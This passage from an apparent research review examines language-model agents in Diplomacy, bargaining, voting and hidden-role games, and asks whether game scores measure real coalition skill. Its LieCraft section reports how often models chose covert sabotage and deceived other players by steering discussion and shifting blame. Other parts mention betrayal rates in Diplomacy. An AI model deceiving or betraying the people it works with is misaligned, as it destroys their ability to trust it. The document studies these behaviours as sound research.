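| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 0.5% |
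| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning reaches the most agreements, but in two-thirds of them at least one party would have done better by walking away. DeepSeek V4 Flash has by far the best combined record of reaching agreements and avoiding such deals.

In a longer experiment, the same parties negotiated 20 times and rated each other's trustworthiness after each negotiation. By the fifth, 82.5% to 100% of the honest parties' assessments gave the saboteur the lowest rating, depending on the model and the rating method. Yet giving models these ratings did not reliably increase agreement.

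The models needed instructions on how to use the ratings. In one set of games, Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal 45.5% of the time without ratings and 68.5% with ratings and instructions. With the same instructions but random ratings, it reached a deal 55.5% of the time. About 13 points of the 23-point gain therefore seem to come from knowing whom to trust.

Some failures came from poor reasoning about the vote. In these cases, an honest party predicted that the saboteur would reject a proposal, concluded that the proposal would fail and voted against it too. But the other four votes would have been enough to pass it, so the honest party's vote defeated it.

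Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy harness also shows each model its labels for the other powers. If Sarker and colleagues' result carries over to Diplomacy, a model could correctly label Russia an enemy and still fail to use that knowledge when choosing whom to support.

### Dividing a payoff

In a game with three or more players, some players can leave another out of a deal. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that non-binding messages reduced how often small models switched actions from 63.8% to 18.9% of the time, but their games had only two players, so no pair could unite against a third.

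The simplest game with that possibility has three players. Any two of them can claim a prize of 1 and divide it between themselves, while a player alone gets nothing. Suppose England and France agree to take half each. Germany can offer France 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both of them. England, who now has nothing, can then offer Germany 0.5 and keep the other 0.5. Some pair of players can always improve on the current split by making a new deal.

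Game theorists describe this with the core, the set of divisions that no group can beat by leaving and sharing what it can earn on its own. Here, each pair must receive at least 1. Writing e, f and g for the three shares:

- e + f ≥ 1
- e + g ≥ 1
- f + g ≥ 1

Adding the three inequalities gives 2(e + f + g) ≥ 3, so the players would need at least 1.5 in total. They have only 1, so the core is empty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls this "the formal content of an unstable alliance".

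The Shapley value measures how much each player adds on average when the players arrive one at a time in random order. In a three-player game where any two players can secure a total of 1, the first to arrive adds nothing, the second completes a pair and adds 1, and the third adds nothing. Each player arrives second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. This split looks fair but isn't stable, because any two players could leave and take 1/2 each.

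The two answers differ in another way when votes have unequal weight. Suppose England has two votes, France and Germany have one each, and a division needs three votes to pass. England can pass a division with either France or Germany, but they cannot pass one without England.

- England has half the votes.
- Its Shapley value is 2/3, because it completes the winning group in four of the six orders. France and Germany have 1/6 each.
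- In the core, England gets everything. If France held out for a share, England and Germany could take that share and divide it between them.

No published experiment seems to have had language models play a weighted game like this. Such a test would be inexpensive and would show whether a model playing England follows the vote count and settles for half, or notices that its partners compete with each other and gets close to everything.

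*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes convex games, in which a newcomer adds more value the larger the group already is. The Shapley value and the core are easier to reconcile in these games because the Shapley value always lies in the core. Diplomacy alliances are probably not convex, since an extra ally eventually adds less help and also wants a share of the same 34 centers.

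### What models do in coalition games

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), agents running on models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3) sorted themselves into groups. Each group earned a value based on its members' combined abilities, minus a deduction for coordination, and the members split it equally.

The researchers counted how often the final grouping was Nash-stable, meaning that no agent would gain by switching groups or working alone. Across 2,400 trials, the rate was 41.8% with an ordinary prompt, 58.4% with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and 73.2% with a prompt that took the agents through five steps for comparing groups.

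Guo and colleagues point out that an agent which consistently prefers a bad group still helps to keep the grouping stable, so stability isn't the same as skill at building a coalition. Their worked example also has a problem, because its stable outcome is for every agent to work alone. Two agents who join up get about 0.10 each, and all three together get about 0.02 each, but by the same formula each agent would get between 0.30 and 0.34 alone.

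The equal split also removes the bargaining. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) includes some bargaining by giving self-interested agents a procedure for estimating what each contributed and negotiating payment from those estimates. But the procedure gives the agents a standard of fairness, so the outcome can't show what they would have demanded without one.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared models with people in a new multiplayer bargaining game, in which software can calculate an upper limit on how much the group could gain. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, captured 62% of the surplus, and people captured 59%. Similar totals can come from different ways of bargaining, but comparing them with the upper limit shows that both groups left a lot of value unclaimed, which no Diplomacy score can reveal.

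### Proposals and votes

Legislative bargaining adds formal proposals and votes to the problem of dividing a payoff. *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (2024) describes the voting rule by the number of yes votes a proposal needs. With three players, requiring one vote makes the proposer a dictator, requiring two is majority rule, and requiring three gives every player a veto.

The order of proposals can matter more than fairness. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar in at most three rounds, and in theory Alice gets all of it. Suppose that Alice proposes in the first and third rounds, Bob proposes in the second, two votes are enough, and a player with nothing to lose votes yes. The reasoning runs backwards:

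1. In the third round, Alice can claim the dollar, because a rejection would leave everyone with nothing.
2. In the second round, Carol knows she will get nothing later, so she will accept nothing now. Bob can claim the dollar with her vote.
3. In the first round, Carol again expects nothing later. Alice can claim the dollar with her vote.

A proposer has to work out who will vote yes and why. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) found that models were bad at this.

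In Ali's games, one representative asks for a plan, another makes the only offer, and all three vote. If the offer fails, everyone gets a fallback payoff. One game offered these plans:

| Plan | Proposer | Party making the request | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

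The vote had to be unanimous. The proposer offered the plan that would have given it 77, but the party that would have dropped to 33 voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer ended up with 41. It could have received 57 by offering the other compromise, which was better than the fallback for all three parties.

This was typical. Ali ran 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in all three roles. The party at risk always requested a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered one in only six games. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one in about 30 games.

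When Ali showed the proposer how many parties would gain from each plan, the number of mutually beneficial agreements rose to 31, a large improvement that only matched random choice. The other party's request would probably have passed every time if put to a vote, since voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone and the party at risk vetoed all 83 that would have hurt it.

An earlier experiment compared voting rules using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. In games with conflicting interests, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and all 15 made at least one party worse off. Two offers passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. The veto that unanimity gave each party protected the weakest one, but it usually left the whole group with the fallback outcome.

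The requests show that the party that voted no had already suggested a compromise but had no way to get it onto the ballot. Someone who saw only the ballots would blame that party. In Diplomacy, a power in that position could support another power instead, or threaten to. Ali's experiments used the same model in every role of a given run and a fixed list of plans, so they don't show how a stronger model or a group of different models would bargain.

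### Hidden-role games

Players in hidden-role games have to persuade a group while some of them conceal which side they are on. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. A werewolf survives by making the group suspect someone else. The game has almost no tactics apart from talking and voting, so a player can't make up for poor persuasion with good moves on a board.

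Google added Werewolf to Kaggle's Game Arena, its public contest for models, in February 2026. Models play both villagers and werewolves, so the game tests whether they can spot lies as well as tell them. The leaderboard of 22 January 2026 ranks models by an equilibrium rating and lists the average cost per game. Gemini 3 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second.

The same two models led the contest's chess ratings, so general ability may explain much of their success at Werewolf. The result does not indicate how models released since then would rank.

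Werewolf assigns players their roles, so it can't show whether a model would choose to deceive. In *LieCraft*, by Olson and colleagues, five players go on three missions, and before each one, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Only defectors learn the other players' roles.

During a mission, the players take turns playing cards from a shared hand, and the software shuffles the cards before revealing them. A defector tries to get enough harmful cards into the pile without being detected. Harmful cards don't always indicate a defector, because bad luck would force five honest players to play three of them about 9% of the time. The players then discuss what happened, and the cooperators can accuse someone by majority vote. Under one set of payoffs, a defector earns 5 points for successful sabotage, and cooperators gain 5 for accusing a defector but lose 5 for accusing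 another cooperator.

Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models from mid-2025 or earlier, several generations behind those of late 2026. They left out the strongest models of the time because of the cost. The games used the same rules in ten settings, from a fantasy quest to an insurance company. The table shows how often five of the models chose to cooperate.

| Model | All ten settings | Insurance | Policing | Fantasy | Criminal |
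|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 99% | 86% | 71% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 | 78% | 95% | 87% | 12% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 100% | 12% | 85% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 23% | 22% | 13% | 16% |

The setting strongly affected how some models played. Gemma 3 27B always cooperated as an insurer but defected 88% of the time in the policing version, which had the same rules.

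More than nine in ten of Claude's defections came in two settings, the fantasy quest and the criminal setting. The fantasy quest looks most like an ordinary game. The criminal setting reverses the usual roles, so defecting there apparently means helping undercover police. Claude may have been willing to deceive mainly when it saw the lie as part of a game or as the right thing to do. This fits Olson and colleagues' warning that a model's lying in a game may be weak evidence that it would lie elsewhere.

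Gemini 2.5 Flash defected 80% of the time in *LieCraft*, yet it broke the smallest share of promises of the four models Duffy and colleagues tracked in Diplomacy. One possible reason is that *LieCraft* sets its payoffs so that a lone defector should earn more on average than a cooperator, to make up for the risk of being caught. A model playing only for points would therefore have a good reason to defect.

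A model's willingness to deceive was distinct from its skill at deceiving. Claude had the highest overall skill rating (33.7) and was the most successful saboteur when it did defect, while Gemini had the second-lowest rating (21.8). Models that were better at identifying defectors also tended to be better at sabotage. Open-weight models modified to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests defected more often but were worse at achieving their goals.

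GPT-4o classified the successful deceptive messages, and people who checked 100 of its labels largely agreed with them. Most models relied on steering the discussion or shifting blame to another player. Outright falsehoods made up at most 9% of any model's successful deceptions.

### How the games compare with Diplomacy

Few researchers publish a price per game, so the table also estimates from the rules how many answers models have to give.

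| Game | Does agreement create value? | Do deals bind? | Can researchers separate tactics from talk? | Cost of one game | Can they compute the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | For the allies, at other players' expense | No | Only with controls, such as one order engine for every seat | $0.75 to $12.50 in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark; about 1,400 answers if all seven powers last until 1925 | No |
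| Scorable deals | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though players also need arithmetic | About 26 answers, or up to 75 with votes | Yes, by checking every deal |
| Ali's three-party votes | Yes, if the plan beats the fallback | Yes | Yes, by comparing requests, offers and votes | 5 answers | Yes |
| Werewolf | No, one side wins | No, but votes do | The game is nearly all talk | Google lists a price for each model | Not in practice |
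| *LieCraft* | For the cooperators | No | Partly, because the software records every card | A few hundred answers | Only in simplified cases |

One long Diplomacy game requires as many model responses as about 50 games of scorable deals, so using scorable deals would help with the small samples that make Diplomacy rankings so uncertain. *Welfare Diplomacy* lets everyone gain from peace but keeps the long games and non-binding promises. None of the shorter games lets a player make private promises to several partners, benefit from their help for years of game time, and then break its word to one of them.

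## Whether skill at the game carries over to real coalitions

Diplomacy has private promises, long games and allies who can turn on each other, so it resembles politics more than most bargaining games do. Every, the company behind AI Diplomacy, claims that a model's improvement in the game with a better prompt "tells you how the model will respond to a real-world task." That may be true, but the game's rules differ from real coalition politics in ways that favor some skills over others.

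### Five differences

Coalition politics here covers both parties that form a government and states that form an alliance.

| Feature | In Diplomacy | In coalition politics | Likely bias in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | 34 centers, so one power's gain is soon another's loss | Partners can create value for each other | Favors players who take over players who find shared gains |
| Enforcement | None | Treaties, courts, written agreements and side payments | Overstates the reward for betrayal and leaves out building institutions |
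| Decisions | One mind per power | Leaders answer to parties and voters | Makes it too easy to promise and to switch sides |
| Information | Everyone sees every unit, and everyone wants 18 centers | Strength and aims are partly hidden | Gives little credit for finding out what others want |
| Time | A known final year in most tests | The same parties and states meet again | Overstates the reward for late betrayal |

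Games with gains from agreement, such as the scorable deals, correct for the first difference but not for all the others.

### Partners nobody needs

When the winners divide a fixed prize taken from the losers, each extra partner leaves less for the others. The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1962 that in this situation, rational players with perfect information who can pay each other for support will form only minimal winning coalitions, which would no longer win if any member left.

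Suppose four parties hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 of a parliament's 100 seats. The largest and smallest together have 55, which is enough to govern. If they add the party with 20 seats, they have to give it ministries they could have kept. Diplomacy players follow the same reasoning when they "sharpen" a draw by eliminating a survivor they don't need.

Real parties often don't. Improta (2023), in *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, classified 698 governments in 20 countries between 1945 and 2021:

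| Type of government | Share |
|---|---|
| Coalition with more parties than it needs | 31% |
| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5% |
| Minority government of one or more parties | 23.9% |
| Single party with a majority | 16.5% |

Oversized coalitions outnumber minimal winning ones by only about 17 governments, and Switzerland, where the main parties govern together by custom, contributes 26 governments to the data. If all 26 count as oversized, leaving Switzerland out would put minimal winning coalitions slightly ahead. But Riker predicted that only minimal winning coalitions would form, and they make up only about 41% of governments even when only coalitions are counted.

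Improta suggests that parties care about policy as well as office, and that they bargain with incomplete information. A party may also stay out of government to avoid losing votes at the next election. Diplomacy has no equivalent, because a power always benefits from another center. A model that had learned to drop every partner it could spare, which is useful in Diplomacy, would be poorly prepared for coalition bargaining in many parliaments.

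### Ending the game with a treaty

In *Adapting the DIPLOMACY Board Game Concept for 21st Century International Relations Teaching*, Mattlin (2018) compares the standard game to offensive realism, a theory in which states can rely only on themselves and look for chances to gain power over each other. He thinks winning is almost impossible without breaking a promise.

For his university course, Mattlin changed the rules so that players could win without betrayal. Students played in teams of two, and a separate team acted as peace mediators. The surviving teams could end the game by signing an agreement on their final ranking. They then had to withdraw units and hand over territory until the board matched that ranking.

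In the first course, the first team eliminated became the mediators, but the other players didn't see them as neutral. Mattlin then appointed mediators from the start, and the next two games both ended in a signed agreement. In 2016, the mediators' first attempt failed badly. They returned with a detailed plan and a sequence of talks, and eventually won over Russia, which looked likely to move from second place to first if the game continued. In 2017, Italy held out for another team's territory, was refused, and signed anyway.

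Two games among tired students, with no comparison group, can't show that the new rules caused the peace. But they do show a skill that the standard game has little use for: designing a settlement that a player will sign even though it expects to gain by fighting on. Real negotiators can spend a long time on this. Dutch parties take almost 80 days on average to agree on a government, according to Improta, while the models in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark get three rounds of messages per turn.

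A losing team in one of Mattlin's courses tried to create an institution by itself. It declared neutrality and asked the other teams to respect it, but they ignored the request. The team could offer only its word, whereas a real state can have other states guarantee its neutrality in a treaty.

### When the players will meet again

Arnold has also used the game in teaching, as a two-week exercise at the start of an introductory course. Arnold (2014) reports in *Where's the Diplomacy in Diplomacy?* that most alliances are falling apart by the last class, when students compete to betray each other.

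A small example shows why a deadline matters. Suppose two allies each gain 3 points a year by cooperating, but either can gain 10 points by betraying the other, after which both get 1 point a year.

- With five years left, loyalty earns 15 points and betrayal earns 14.
- With four years left, loyalty earns 12 and betrayal earns 13.

Each ally can make this calculation, so each expects a betrayal with four years left and has a reason to strike with five years left. The same reasoning applies with six years left, and so on back to the start of the game.

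If the partnership always has a 90% chance of lasting another year, loyalty earns 30 points on average and betrayal earns 19. Loyalty earns more in this example as long as the chance of another year is above 78%.

Parties in government are closer to the second case. Tavits (2008), in *The Role of Parties' Past Behavior in Coalition Formation*, studied coalitions in eastern and western Europe from 1950 to 2006. Parties became less likely to govern together again after their coalition broke up in conflict or one of them walked out. Further tests indicated that former partners were punishing the defectors. Coalition partners also face a deadline, since they know roughly when the next election is due, but they may need each other again after it.

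In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, the prompts give the final year, and each game starts afresh. If a model betrays England in 1925, the model playing England in the next game will not know about it. A league in which players kept their names and could look up each other's records would better test whether a model protects its reputation.

### Voters at home and aims in private

A prime minister who wants to change coalition partners has to persuade a party first, and later the voters. Mattlin's two-player teams faced a little of this, because teammates had to agree on a plan before offering it to other players. Some pairs worked well together, while friction in others affected their play. A single model can promise France an alliance in the spring and attack in the fall without explaining itself to anyone on its own side.

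Domestic politics can also strengthen a negotiator. A minister can refuse a demand by saying parliament would never approve it, and the other side may believe this. A Diplomacy player can invent a similar excuse but has no parliament to make it credible. The game therefore omits domestic politics as a source of bargaining power as well as a constraint.

Because the board is visible, players can't exaggerate the size of their armies, so the game tests lies about intentions much better than lies about strength. Players also all want supply centers, so they rarely have to discover what a partner values most. In many real talks, that discovery is what makes a deal possible, as when one party learns that another would give up the finance ministry to get its way on farm policy.

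Players can still misread each other. In discussions after the game, Mattlin's students often learned that others had interpreted their actions differently than they intended, and that a message meant to build trust had conveyed distrust. These misreadings probably do resemble those in real negotiation.

### Where the resemblance is real

The strongest case that skill at Diplomacy carries over to real coalitions comes from relations between states. No world government can force a great power to keep its word, and a state under threat may need help from a neighbor it doesn't trust. According to Arnold, Calhamer drew on an article about Europe between the Congress of Vienna and 1914 when he designed the game. Its author argued that several roughly equal powers were the best guarantee of peace, because the rest could unite against any aggressor. Diplomacy players unite in the same way to block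 the player who is ahead.

Arnold also uses the game to explain why the Concert of Europe, the informal system of meetings among the great powers after 1815, failed to prevent war. The powers met only in response to crises, so, like players near the end of a game, they could not be sure of future dealings with one another.

A Diplomacy result is therefore more relevant to an arms race or a ceasefire than to forming a cabinet. Even the game's resemblance to relations between states is disputed. Mattlin describes offensive realism as influential but outside the mainstream, especially in Europe, and thinks the game exaggerates even that theory's picture of conflict.

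### Three tests of what a score measures

Researchers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. They usually check it in three ways:

- Convergent validity: the score agrees with other measures of the same ability. A model that scores well in Diplomacy should also do well at forming coalitions in other games.
- Discriminant validity: the score differs from measures of other abilities. If chess ratings predict it just as well, it probably isn't measuring coalition skill.
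- Predictive validity: the score forecasts results that matter outside the test, such as whether a model reaches a good agreement for a real client.

Some evidence on the first comes from Duffy and colleagues' work on models from mid-2025, several generations behind those of late 2026. A good coalition builder should know who its friends are. About 40% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick rated a relationship more warmly than the other power did, yet its benchmark score was only 2.2 points below the leader's. Kimi-K2's ratings matched the other power's 60% to 70% of the time, and it had the highest betrayal rate of the four models tracked. Evidently, a model can score well without reading relationships accurately, and reading them accurately doesn't mean it will keep its promises. The ratings are only the models' own opinions, so they are a rough measure of this skill.

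For the second test, researchers need to compare Diplomacy scores with measures that involve no negotiation. This is especially important because, in Wongkamjan and colleagues' experiment, CICERO gained far more from playing a good country than from talking. Gemini 3 Pro led CodeSOTA's Diplomacy table and also the Werewolf and chess ratings in Google's contest, a pattern that general ability alone would produce.

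### The correlation with Chatbot Arena

Only one correlation between game scores and an outside measure has been published. Across 12 models, game scores correlated at 0.651 with Chatbot Arena ratings, which Duffy and colleagues see as a sign that general reasoning ability carries over to strategic play.

The 95% confidence interval is wide (about 0.12 to 0.89), and four models account for most of the correlation. o3, Kimi-K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini have high values on both measures, and among the other eight the correlation is about −0.06. This doesn't show that the relationship disappears among weaker models, because selecting models by their game score tends to weaken a correlation and the interval for those eight is about −0.73 to 0.67.

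Some individual results fit the overall pattern badly. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest Arena rating of the 12 models, at 1316, but its game score of 38.1 is higher than the 31.1 of Mistral-Small, which has a rating of 1349.

Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share about 42% of their variation. Based on the published margins of error, chance in the 20-game averages accounts for roughly another 8%. About half of the variation in game scores would then reflect real differences that the Arena ratings miss. These could include coalition skill, but also knowing the map, writing valid support orders, or attacking instead of holding. This breakdown is very approximate because the interval is wide.

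A useful test of coalition skill should probably correlate somewhat with general ability, since negotiating takes reasoning and clear language, but it should also predict something that general ability doesn't. A higher correlation with Arena ratings therefore wouldn't be better evidence of coalition skill, because at 0.95 the games would tell researchers little that they couldn't learn from the ratings.

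### Evidence from outside the game

Nobody seems to have published a study that links Diplomacy results, for people or for models, to success in negotiations outside the game. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* links tactics to success only within the game.

For people, the closest evidence comes from classroom studies, whose results concern learning and interest. Of the 42 students who gave Mattlin feedback, 40 thought they had learned the material better than in a traditional lecture course. He didn't test whether they negotiated better afterwards. Arnold noticed that students became interested in international relations sooner, but had never taught the course without the game and so had nothing to compare it with.

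One of Mattlin's findings suggests that behavior in the game may not carry over. After weeks of trying to conquer the board, only one of 31 students thought that real international relations were moving toward a war of all against all. Mattlin hadn't surveyed their views beforehand, so the course may have changed them. Still, the students could play ruthlessly without believing that the real world works that way, and a model's conduct in the game may also be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

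The main claim that models carry skills from Diplomacy over to other tasks comes from the company that grew out of AI Diplomacy. It says that after training on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, Qwen3-235B improved by more than 10% on other games, including the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. It says the model also did better on Tau2, a test of customer-support conversations.

If these gains hold up, they would show that the training helped with something general, but not that it taught coalition building, because Wordle has no other players to negotiate with. The model may have become better at following a procedure and using software tools, which customer-support tests also require. Good Start Labs' *diplomacy-235b-lora*, a public description of one such trained model, doesn't resolve the question, because the run it describes stopped after 25 of 240 planned updates, had no separate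 evaluation, and may not be the run that produced the claimed gains.

Independent work on other games suggests that transfer is uneven. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models on different conversational games and measured how well they then played the others. On some games, models improved more from training on other games than from training on the game itself. Training on spatial games, such as exploring an environment, transferred best. Diplomacy combines conversation with a map, so a model trained on it could improve at other tasks mainly because it reads maps better.

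### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test this in people by randomly assigning negotiation students to play either full-press or no-press Diplomacy for the same number of hours. All the students would then negotiate an unfamiliar deal among several parties, with partners who didn't know which version they had played. Both groups would have practiced tactics, so if the full-press group reached better deals, the likely reason would be its practice at negotiating.

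For models, the task outside the game should have real stakes. For example, a model could negotiate for one of several community groups dividing a shared budget, with everyone aware that it is an AI. The researchers would record whether the groups agreed and how much the model's group gained. To cover much of what Diplomacy leaves out, they would check three months later whether the agreement had held and ask the other groups if they would deal with the model again.

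The analysis would have to separate coalition skill from general ability. Suppose Diplomacy scores correlate at 0.6 with success in the budget talks, and both correlate at 0.7 with general ability. The correlation that remains after accounting for general ability is:

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.22

Most of the apparent link between a model's skill at Diplomacy and its skill in real coalitions would reflect general ability, so researchers should control for that. They should also control for the model's score in no-press Diplomacy, where players can't exchange messages, to remove the effect of tactical skill.

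Such a study would need about 49 models, many more than the existing benchmark includes, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 that remains after both adjustments. It would need more if many of the models came from the same few families. With 12 models, it could reliably detect only a remaining correlation of nearly 0.8 or higher.
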